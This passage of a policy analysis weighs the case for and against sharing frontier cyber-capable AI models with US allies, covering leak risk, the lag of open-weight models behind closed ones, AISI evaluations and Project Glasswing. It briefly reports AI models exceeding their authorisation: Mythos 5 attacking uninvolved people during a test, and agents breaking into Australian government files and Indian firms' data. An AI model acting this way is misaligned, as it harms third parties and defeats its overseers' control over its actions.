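| Independent reproduction | None | None | Little, unless testers learn how the model works | Some, because engineers can study the model |

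An ally's mistake can make the supplier permanently lose control of a model only if the ally holds the weights. The AI Diffusion rule reflected this difference by restricting weights but not ordinary use. The June order had its greatest effect on ordinary users, though excluding allies at that level does the least to prevent a leak.

### What each added partner contributes

A simple calculation shows how small risks add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each partner has the same chance p of leaking a model, and that a leak by one partner makes a leak by another no more or less likely. Each partner then has a chance of 1 − p of keeping the model safe, and the chance that all n partners do so is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is

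1 − (1 − p)^n

If each partner independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 9.6 per cent with ten partners and about 26 per cent with thirty. A supplier could therefore have good reason to trust each partner and still face a substantial overall risk. If the partners hold the model's weights, a single leak would release the whole model.

The choice of partners can matter more than their number. Replacing one of the ten with a partner whose chance of a leak is 10 per cent raises the total chance from 9.6 to 17.8 per cent, because that partner adds about as much risk as the other nine combined.

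An early leak does more harm than a late one, which the calculation so far leaves out. If rivals would catch up in six months anyway, a leak on the first day shortens the supplier's lead by six months, and a leak after five months shortens it by one month. Suppose each partner's 1 per cent chance of a leak is spread evenly over the six months. The average loss, counting cases without a leak as zero, is then about nine days with ten partners and 25 days with thirty.

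Supporters of restriction can fairly object to this average. The first weeks may matter most, because defenders have had no time to fix the flaws that the new model can find. An adversary could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research, which would extend the loss beyond the six months. And each new model exposes the supplier to the risk of a leak again. Even so, for the same thirty partners, a 26 per cent chance of a leak sounds much worse than an average loss of 25 days from a six-month lead.

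The assumption of independence is also wrong in practice. Partners are likely to share cloud providers, login software and security standards, so a single flaw may expose many of them at once. In the extreme case, where each of the ten partners still has a 1 per cent chance of a leak but all depend on the same component, they leak together or not at all, and the chance of any leak is only 1 per cent. However the partners' risks are linked, the chance of at least one leak must lie between 1 and 10 per cent, so the 9.6 per cent calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

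That holds only if each partner's own risk stays at 1 per cent. Sharing a component can raise that risk, because attackers have more reason to look for a flaw in it and can reuse a method that has worked once. A shared flaw is also harder to contain. The supplier can close a single leaked account, but it may have to suspend every partner if their shared login system fails. A good common standard would lower each partner's risk, but any remaining failure would be more widespread.

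### Why controls weaken over time

The six months in the example stood for the time that rivals need to catch up. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), explains why controls tend to weaken even when governments do not change them. Once someone has demonstrated a frontier capability, it usually becomes cheaper to reproduce, because hardware improves, algorithms need less computing power and knowledge spreads. In Sytsma's framework, actors have an incentive to acquire a capability once it is worth more to them than it costs, so a falling cost gives more actors that incentive. Eventually more actors want the capability than the control regime (the set of rules and the bodies that enforce them) will tolerate, and the regime has to prevent the rest from acquiring it.

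As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each value a capability at a different whole number of millions, from $1 million to $100 million. If it costs $80 million, 20 groups find it worth acquiring. If the cost halves every year, 60 do after one year and 80 after two. Suppose also that the regime tolerates 15 users and can police 50 others. It has to stop 5 groups at the start, 45 after one year and 65 after two, which is 15 more than it can police.

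In this example, an export control that doubles the cost of the capability would help, but only by delaying each group that wants it by exactly one year. Cheaper enforcement would also help. If the regime could police a hundred groups for the same money, its budget would always be enough.

Sytsma reaches similar conclusions in general terms. Tools that raise the cost of acquisition, such as export controls and rules on cloud access, mostly affect actors near the point where the capability is worth buying. These tools gain governments a limited period, which they can extend through enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. In Sytsma's framework, a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. A declining regime may therefore still avoid failure, but Sytsma doubts that cost-raising tools can contain a capability permanently.

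Under the framework, an allied state that wants a capability but lacks permission is another actor the regime has to police. If the supplier grants permission, the regime saves that effort, but the supplier takes on the risk that the new partner will leak the capability.

Another RAND study, *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026), distinguishes channels that society can monitor from channels that it can't, and examines when a change in their relative cost reduces uncontrolled spread, has little effect on it or makes it worse. It could get worse if, for example, users who lose access to a closed American model download an open-weight Chinese one. A company in Warsaw that does this is no more dangerous than before, but the American developer can no longer see what it does. If a criminal customer does the same, the developer loses the chance to catch him. How often users switch depends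 partly on how good the downloadable model is.

### How long denial lasts

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by matching an open-weight model to an earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of capability. The difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

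The comparisons behind this estimate are uncertain. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and the closed GPT-5.5 Pro, also released that April, scored 159.4. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, which overlaps the ranges of both closed models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measured the gap for cyber security alone. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a technically trained beginner could solve to ones that take a professional more than ten years to learn. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the leading closed models of February, a gap of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months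 behind. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised rates, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro performed worse.

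In April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever observed. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that this did not show whether the next open-weight models would do the same with the newer ones. CAISI, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but well short of the strongest American models.

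### The tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, before the model's weights were due for release, and updated it in August. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

One of the evaluators' two tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets, from causing a crash to taking control of the program. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Neither model took full control, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

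The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about twenty machines on four connected subnetworks. A human expert would need roughly twenty hours to complete it. The evaluators gave each model a starting point inside the network and a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. On average, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

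The network was much easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no defenders or defensive software, models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a path through it. Kimi K3 succeeded completely in one of ten attempts, a sample so small that its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the evaluators could run only some of their usual tests, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The assessment is good evidence that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and worse than the leading closed models, but weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against a real company.

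Its finding that open-weight models could not take full control in ExploitBench was out of date within a few weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August, and Anthropic tested it on the same flaws. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete, working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the jump in April, did so in 56. On this test, an open-weight model had almost caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months.

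Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours tighter control of such models, so its results need independent confirmation. Anthropic also used the April preview for the comparison, although it had released the stronger Mythos 5 by June. Epoch's newer figures are less dramatic. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, that means models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both results can be right, because Epoch's index combines several kinds of hacking task and GLM-5.3 may be unusually good at the kind ExploitBench measures.

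The published estimates, including those that Epoch lists in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, fall within a fairly narrow range.

| Published | What the test measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Almost 7 months |
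| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

The rise in the cyber figure between July and October does not prove that the gap has widened, since AISI and Epoch used different tests. RUSI calls the lag of a few months widely cited but open to challenge. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that estimate, Epoch's four months would be closer to eight. But the analysis also says that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may serve a degraded version.

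The lag also depends on the adversary. A state or a large criminal group can rent the machines needed to run a model the size of Kimi K3, but someone with a home computer has to wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag for hacking ability, and the example of the ten partners used about the right scale. But that lag is the longest that denying access could keep the capability from everyone else, and it assumes no leaks. Most of the delay would remain if the supplier gave careful allies access, so excluding them preserves only the time that would have been lost through them.

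### What the months are worth

A six-month head start helps only if defenders use it, and they often leave known flaws open for longer than that. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, all of which organisations could have fixed without a frontier model.

A software fix can help attackers if it becomes public before users receive it. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's source code before sending them to users in an update. In October a report listed by Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding more flaws during the head start would not help much if attackers could read a fix and exploit the flaw before the update arrived. Software makers would also have to deliver updates faster.

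Washington also cannot extend the head start simply by tightening its control of American models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework did not cover open-weight models, and Z.ai and Moonshot could ignore it anyway. Sytsma recommends using the head start to build safeguards around the other things an attacker needs to turn a capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models have spread. Someone trying to make a biological weapon, for instance, needs materials and laboratory equipment as well as instructions. Hacking has fewer such bottlenecks, because attackers with a model and a computer already have most of what they need.

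Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that discoveries made with AI will spread quickly to rivals, so Washington has to turn them into working defences and military capabilities before that happens. Those months of lead time help allied hospitals, banks and power companies only if someone with access to the better model checks their systems too.

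## What allied access does for cyber defence and safety testing

The United States and its allies run the same operating systems, browsers and open-source components, and their banks, suppliers and armed forces exchange data over connected networks. An attacker who gets into a poorly defended allied network may be able to use it to reach a better defended American one. The United States therefore has a security interest of its own in how quickly its allies find and fix flaws.

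The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through a weakness of this kind, a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had known how to exploit for years before hackers leaked its method. Malware attributed to North Korea then used the method to encrypt files on hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide, causing more than $4 billion in losses and disrupting Britain's National Health Service for a day. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a paper on how AI changes the position of weak defenders, that Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, and any computer with the fix installed was immune.

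Both sides of the dispute over access can cite this case. A hacking tool leaked even from one of the most secretive American agencies, and that is a reason to give such tools to as few people as possible. But Microsoft could not repair the flaw the tool exploited while the agency kept it secret, and after the leak the damage depended on how many organisations had installed the fix.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that Europe's cyber security is only as strong as its weakest link. According to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek account of a Politico report, she was responding to news that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the equations underlying two encryption standards. Software makers use encryption to protect messages and verify updates. A government without access to the models must rely on Anthropic to tell it how serious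 the weakness is.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

Murphy and Stone divide the repair of a flaw into four stages, and a defender without a frontier model loses a different amount of time at each.

First, someone finds the flaw and privately tells the vendor (the company or group that maintains the software). Frontier models can greatly speed up this stage. In July 2025, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be fixed before the attack. Everyone who uses SQLite could install that fix. An excluded ally therefore loses little time on software that somebody else is already checking with a good model, but far more on software that only it maintains, such as a tax authority's own systems or a national bank's in-house code.

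*Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said frontier models were finding flaws inside the British government that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find. A government without such models still needs that long to find them.

Next, the vendor confirms the flaw, writes a fix and tests it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. By its own count, vendors met the deadline for 96.9 per cent of flaws, including some extensions. Murphy and Stone concluded in 2025 that writing fixes was not the bottleneck for security in most systems. That may no longer be true when a model reports thousands of flaws. A vendor with access to the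 model can use it to help sort the reports and draft patches. A vendor without access may receive the same reports from outside researchers and have to work through them by hand.

The vendor then releases the patch with a public advisory. As with the Firefox fixes, attackers can use a model to turn the patch and advisory into a working attack, and an old model may be enough. Murphy and Stone report that one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the software's change history. Every defender therefore has to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw, and no government can withhold the tools those attackers use.

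Finally, each organisation has to find out where it runs the affected software, test the update and install it. In March 2017 the American credit agency Equifax received a warning about a flaw in one of its web tools, and its staff patched their systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it two months later and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice the attack for 76 days. An AI tool that kept a list of the company's software might have found the application, but it would not have needed to be a frontier model.

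One slow supplier can delay security fixes for customers in many countries. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that secures internet connections. The makers of web servers and browsers fixed it quickly. But many industrial control systems and firewalls contained one of those web servers, and their owners had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test the whole product. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the fix never came. If a Dutch manufacturer cannot use the best model to check its products, its American customers stay exposed too.

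### Defenders with few resources

Murphy and Stone are most concerned with what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. Such organisations are common. A British government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many trailing-edge organisations have escaped attack because skilled hackers are scarce and prefer more profitable targets. AI removes much of this protection by making each extra attack cheaper and letting less skilled people carry it out.

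The NCSC's measurements of March 2026 support the first half of that argument. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of the simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier. No public model finished the attack. The models did badly at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, and at managing several processes at once. They were also noisy, so a defender watching the network had a fair chance of noticing them. By the July tests of Kimi K3, however, the strongest closed models were completing a similar attack in most of their attempts.

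Defensive AI reaches trailing-edge organisations late. They benefit indirectly when their suppliers use AI to write safer code. But tools that list an organisation's software or watch its network have to fit its particular systems, which takes money and staff. Equifax had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security when it was attacked, and had still not met several of its main goals. If many organisations wait until attacks rise, they will all compete for the same few specialists at once.

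Woodward and Rogoyski extend the argument to states. In their view, a country is also on the trailing edge if its enemies attack with frontier models and its own defenders have none. The comparison works only partly, because a hospital on the trailing edge usually lacks the people to use a better tool, while Germany or Japan has the people and could lack only the tool. Access would therefore help Germany's cyber-security agency straight away but do little for the hospital.

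A small calculation shows how finding and fixing depend on each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program contains 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, the defender finds each one with probability d, and neither search affects the other. The defender closes a share f of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. The average number of flaws open to the attacker is then

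100 × a × (1 − d × f)

Let the attacker have a very good model and find 90 per cent of the flaws (a = 0.9).

| | Defender closes a third of what it finds in time | Defender closes everything it finds in time |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, finds 10 per cent | 87 | 81 |
| Frontier model, finds 90 per cent | 63 | 9 |

This defender gains much more from having both a better model and better patching than from having either alone. Better patching alone barely helps. A better model alone helps more but leaves 63 flaws open, and an attacker may need only one.

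The same formula helps explain a result by Garfinkel and Dafoe, cited by Murphy and Stone, that extra investment on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws and the defender closes all those it finds, the attacker can still use 9 per cent of the total. That share rises to 25 per cent when each side finds half the flaws, then falls back to 9 per cent when each finds 90 per cent. An ally that cannot match the attacker at the higher level does not benefit from the stage at which better models favour defence.

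The example leaves out that two people who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws. A defender with access to the attacker's model would therefore probably do better than the table shows.

### The objection from basic failings

Most successful intrusions still rely on basic failings such as missing patches and default passwords. An ally could fix these with cheap, older models or with no AI at all, so being excluded from the best models would matter much less. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most intrusions rely on basic failings, and they describe dependence on foreign models as a future danger rather than an immediate one.

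British official advice also recommends defences that need no special permission from Washington. In April 2026 the government wrote to business leaders about AI-driven attacks, citing AISI's finding that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Yet, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, it told companies to take the same steps as against ordinary attacks: involve the board, obtain the basic Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up for NCSC warnings. Companies can also buy Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests fixes using publicly available models.

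But past intrusions are an imperfect guide, because they come from a time when skilled attackers were scarce and had easy targets. According to UA.News' *ENISA assesses cyber threat level for the EU as substantial*, ENISA, the European Union's cyber-security agency, reported in November that organisations remained vulnerable to compromise through recently discovered flaws. New Zealand's cyber-security agency, the NCSC, warned in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) that attackers can exploit newly found flaws faster and at greater scale. Every flaw that a model finds also adds to the patches that organisations have to install, which makes basic security harder.

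Installing patches promptly is sometimes not enough. In 2025 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software. Within days Chinese state attackers were exploiting a similar flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed, so even customers who had installed the patch on the first day were exposed. Microsoft was best placed to prevent this, because it could have searched for related flaws before publishing the first fix.

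The objection therefore holds for most hospitals, shops and town councils, which would gain more from installing updates than from access to Mythos. It is weaker for companies that maintain widely used software and for national agencies that check critical systems. Allies could get much of the defensive benefit if a few hundred such organisations had access, and a supplier can vet that many far more easily than a whole economy.

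### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose its partners for Project Glasswing on roughly this principle. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about forty unnamed organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

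The figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and it counts all flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. It also doesn't show how many an older model would have found. Anthropic said that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and that it would shift its support to those tasks. Still, if even a small part of the 10,000 were new and serious, the first partners got a considerable head start in repairing their own code.

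Most European governments did not have access to Mythos. When Politico asked eight national cyber-security agencies about the model in April, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. India's cyber-security agency also could not yet examine the model when the country's finance minister told banks that month to protect themselves against it.

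On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, once each had met its security requirements. They included power, water, health and communications providers and many software vendors. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times listed fourteen of the countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. NATO and Samsung were reportedly among the organisations (9to5Mac, 2026).

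The export order came ten days later. Anthropic had invited ENISA to join, but after the order it told the agency that it would not get access, even though ENISA's purpose was defensive. Two American companies, the industrial-security firm Dragos and the network maker Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* notes that the order did not appear to settle which existing partners could continue, so Anthropic seems to have made those decisions itself.

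Much has changed since Washington lifted the order at the end of June.

| 2026 | Access outside the United States |
|---|---|
| Early July | Anthropic and the administration continue with the extension of Glasswing. The European Commission is still asking for Mythos but has OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1, to American organisations only. |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5. ENISA already has OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. |
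| November | India's cyber-security agency, CERT-In, is running small experiments with Mythos. |

Accounts of the European delay differ in when they start counting. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months of negotiations, while Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts three months from when selected partners got Mythos 5. Three months is about half of closed models' lead over open-weight ones in hacking. In August, while ENISA was still waiting, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, American organisations had had its successor for nine days.

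OpenAI's separate offer made the delay less harmful. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the EU could already use GPT-5.5-Cyber on 1 July, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said he looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic. By September, ENISA had GPT-6 Astra as well (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). A second supplier protects an ally against one company's refusal, but less so against Washington, which had also persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

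India's experience shows that access alone may not achieve much. CERT-In is testing Mythos only on small datasets, because the model runs on outside servers and the agency does not want to expose details of government systems and critical infrastructure. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* quotes a senior official on these concerns and cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. The official did not mention that report, but any foreign agency would hesitate to show its weak points to a supplier that works with another country's hackers. To get the full defensive benefit, an ally would need a way to run the model where neither Anthropic nor Washington can see the results.

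### What AISI's tests contribute

Defenders need to know what a new model can do before attackers get it, and AISI has been unusually good at finding out. By April 2026 it had £100 million of public funding and more than 100 technical staff, had recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and could pay above the standard rates. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but struggled to recruit specialists because of rigid pay scales and slow hiring. The Decoder attributes Europe's poor access to Mythos in April more to this lack of a technical counterpart than to European regulation.

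AISI measures, among other things, how far a model can get on its own through a long cyberattack. In one study listed in AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems*, it tested seven models on two simulated networks it had built for the purpose. AISI published its assessment of Mythos Preview within about a week of the model's announcement, and cautioned that it could not be certain Mythos could break into well-defended systems. The British AI minister said the government had already acted on the results.

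The institute also helps defenders use the models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes joint work with the NCSC on using them to close weaknesses in advance, detect and investigate attacks, and automate the response.

The United States also benefits. Its testing body worked with AISI on the assessment of Kimi K3, and American developers get a second opinion on their safeguards while they can still change the model. If AISI tests a model only after release, attackers may already have found any failures it identifies.

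### The request for American review first

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico's sources were anonymous, but a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September, the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added in the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it promised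 to work with the American government on extending access to international partners as soon as possible, according to Enikos' Greek report *ΗΠΑ*.

A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Mint reports that the official said the companies were American and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that claim, since the American government may have tested the model first. Business Standard, however, describes the White House's request as a change of policy.

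The American reason has some force, because every additional tester is another place where something can go wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports one such accident at AISI: during an evaluation in July, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. But American companies have had similar accidents, so the risk is a stronger argument for safer testing everywhere than for testing in one country first.

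How much Britain loses depends on how long it has to wait. If AISI waited for the full 30 days of government review that the June executive order allows, it would lose about a sixth of a six-month lead. If the two governments tested in parallel, it would lose nothing. A longer wait could also undermine the policy's purpose, because when American agencies find a flaw in common software and the vendor publishes a fix, allies who had no warning become the easiest targets.

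The British government said publicly that it was working closely with Washington and the companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". But British officials privately told the Financial Times that the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the other models, and Google was not one of the two companies named in the reported request. Narayan was confident that the tests would continue but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

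The Decoder's April explanation therefore needs correcting. Technical skill helped AISI get early access when the developers were deciding alone, but could not guarantee that access once the White House became involved.

### When a model breaks into an ally's systems

A frontier model can harm allies that are not allowed to use it. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Business Standard calls it one of the first known cases of an AI agent breaking into a public agency without being told to. CERT-In has said AI agents got into sensitive data held by Indian firms, and The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

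After such an intrusion, the victim needs to know quickly which files the model opened, how it got in and whether anyone has kept a copy. The developer can find much of this in its own records, while the victim may not know about the intrusion at all. If the developer waits a month to tell the victim, the way in may stay open that long, and other agencies with the same software cannot check their systems.

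Business Standard does not report when the Australian intrusion happened or when Canberra learned of it, so its account cannot show whether OpenAI was slow to notify Australia. Albanese's disclosure does show that a close American ally had to deal with the consequences of a test it had no part in. Britain's arrangements with the developers would not have covered such an intrusion, because they concern access to models before release. An ally would need a separate promise from developers to tell it about an intrusion directly, without waiting for Washington to secure American systems first.

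## Why cutting off allies leads them to hedge

A state that has lost access to a frontier model once has to plan for losing it again. It can ask its supplier for better terms, and it can hedge by paying for a fallback. Hedging gradually weakens the alliance. The ally spends money on a second-best system it would not need if it trusted its supplier, and the supplier loses some sales and influence.

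### Power over a hub

The best-known account of this process, Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), is about banks and the internet. Its starting point is that global networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term more briefly as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

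Authority over a hub is of little use without laws and agencies that can exploit it. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments, is based in Belgium, but the European Union's financial powers were so fragmented that it used SWIFT against others only when its members agreed unanimously, at American urging. The NSA could collect huge amounts of data from American internet companies, but in 2019 the United States had no institution that could make those companies cut other countries off.

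The June 2026 order claimed the power to cut off access to AI services. Whoever controls a closed model can also monitor how others use it, which is why India's cyber-security agency limited its tests of Mythos to small datasets.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud services that run them. This hub is easier to leave than SWIFT in one respect, because a ministry can switch to another model even if nobody else does, whereas a bank needs to reach the other banks on SWIFT. The ministry stays with an American model mainly because the model is better, so its reason to stay weakens as the alternatives improve.

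Farrell and Newman expect states to leave a network once the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits. When Washington excluded the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains, Beijing reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman think defection by allies would matter most, because Western European states control important hubs of their own or could credibly build alternatives.

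So far, allies have found it much easier to object to American pressure than to stop depending on the United States. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that also applied to foreign companies, and France's finance minister complained that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Britain, France and Germany then set up a payment channel for trade with Iran outside the American financial system. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Even with the channel, European companies still had more to lose in the American market than to gain in Iran.

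### Why a promise of access is hard to believe

If Washington promised its allies that it would not cut them off again, it would have to keep that promise even when a president believed a model had become dangerous. An ally has no reason to rely on the promise if the United States can break it without serious consequences. Economists call this a commitment problem, and it arises even when the promise is sincere, because a later administration may have other priorities.

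The June order ended without any such promise, since Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that assurances about a capability controlled by one state are never fully credible, and that the problem is worse for AI because the models belong to private companies, which have duties to shareholders and creditors and must obey their home government. An ally therefore needs assurances from both the company and its government, and either could break them.

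Lost sales are a weak deterrent to a cutoff because the Commerce Department makes the decision and the developer loses the revenue. In June, Anthropic cut off its foreign customers' access within hours, despite strong commercial reasons to keep them.

Some allies can threaten to retaliate. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article in The Straits Times, points out that the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make advanced chips. Carrying out such a threat would hurt the ally too and give Washington its own reason to hedge. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) notes that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington feels to make its products at home.

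### When a fallback is worth its price

A simple calculation shows how much distrust it takes before an ally hedges. Let q be the chance that the supplier cuts the ally off during the next five years, and L the loss that this would cause. A fallback would avoid a share s of the loss and costs K over the same period. The ally gains by buying the fallback when

q × s × L > K

Suppose, for illustration, that a cutoff would cost the ally $40 billion and that a $2 billion fallback would avoid half of that loss. The fallback would save $20 billion if a cutoff happened, so it is worth buying once q, the probability of a cutoff, passes 10 per cent.

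One cutoff can push q well past that level. Suppose the ally thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Washington is restrained, in which case the chance of a cutoff in any five years is 2 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that Washington is ready to use its power, in which case it is 40 per cent. Out of 1,000 such situations, the 900 with a restrained government produce 18 cutoffs and the other 100 produce 40. The total is 58, so q is 5.8 per cent and the ally does not hedge.

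Suppose a cutoff now happens. Of the 58 possible cutoffs, 40 come from a government that is ready to use its power, so the ally raises its estimate of the chance that it is facing such a government from 10 to 69 per cent. Its estimate of the chance of another cutoff in the next five years rises to 28 per cent.

A guarantee lowers q only to the extent that it would restrain a government that wants to cut the ally off. In the table, the weak guarantee would prevent half of the cutoffs such a government would otherwise make, and the strong one would prevent three-quarters.

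| Situation | Chance of a cutoff (q) | Expected saving from the fallback | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
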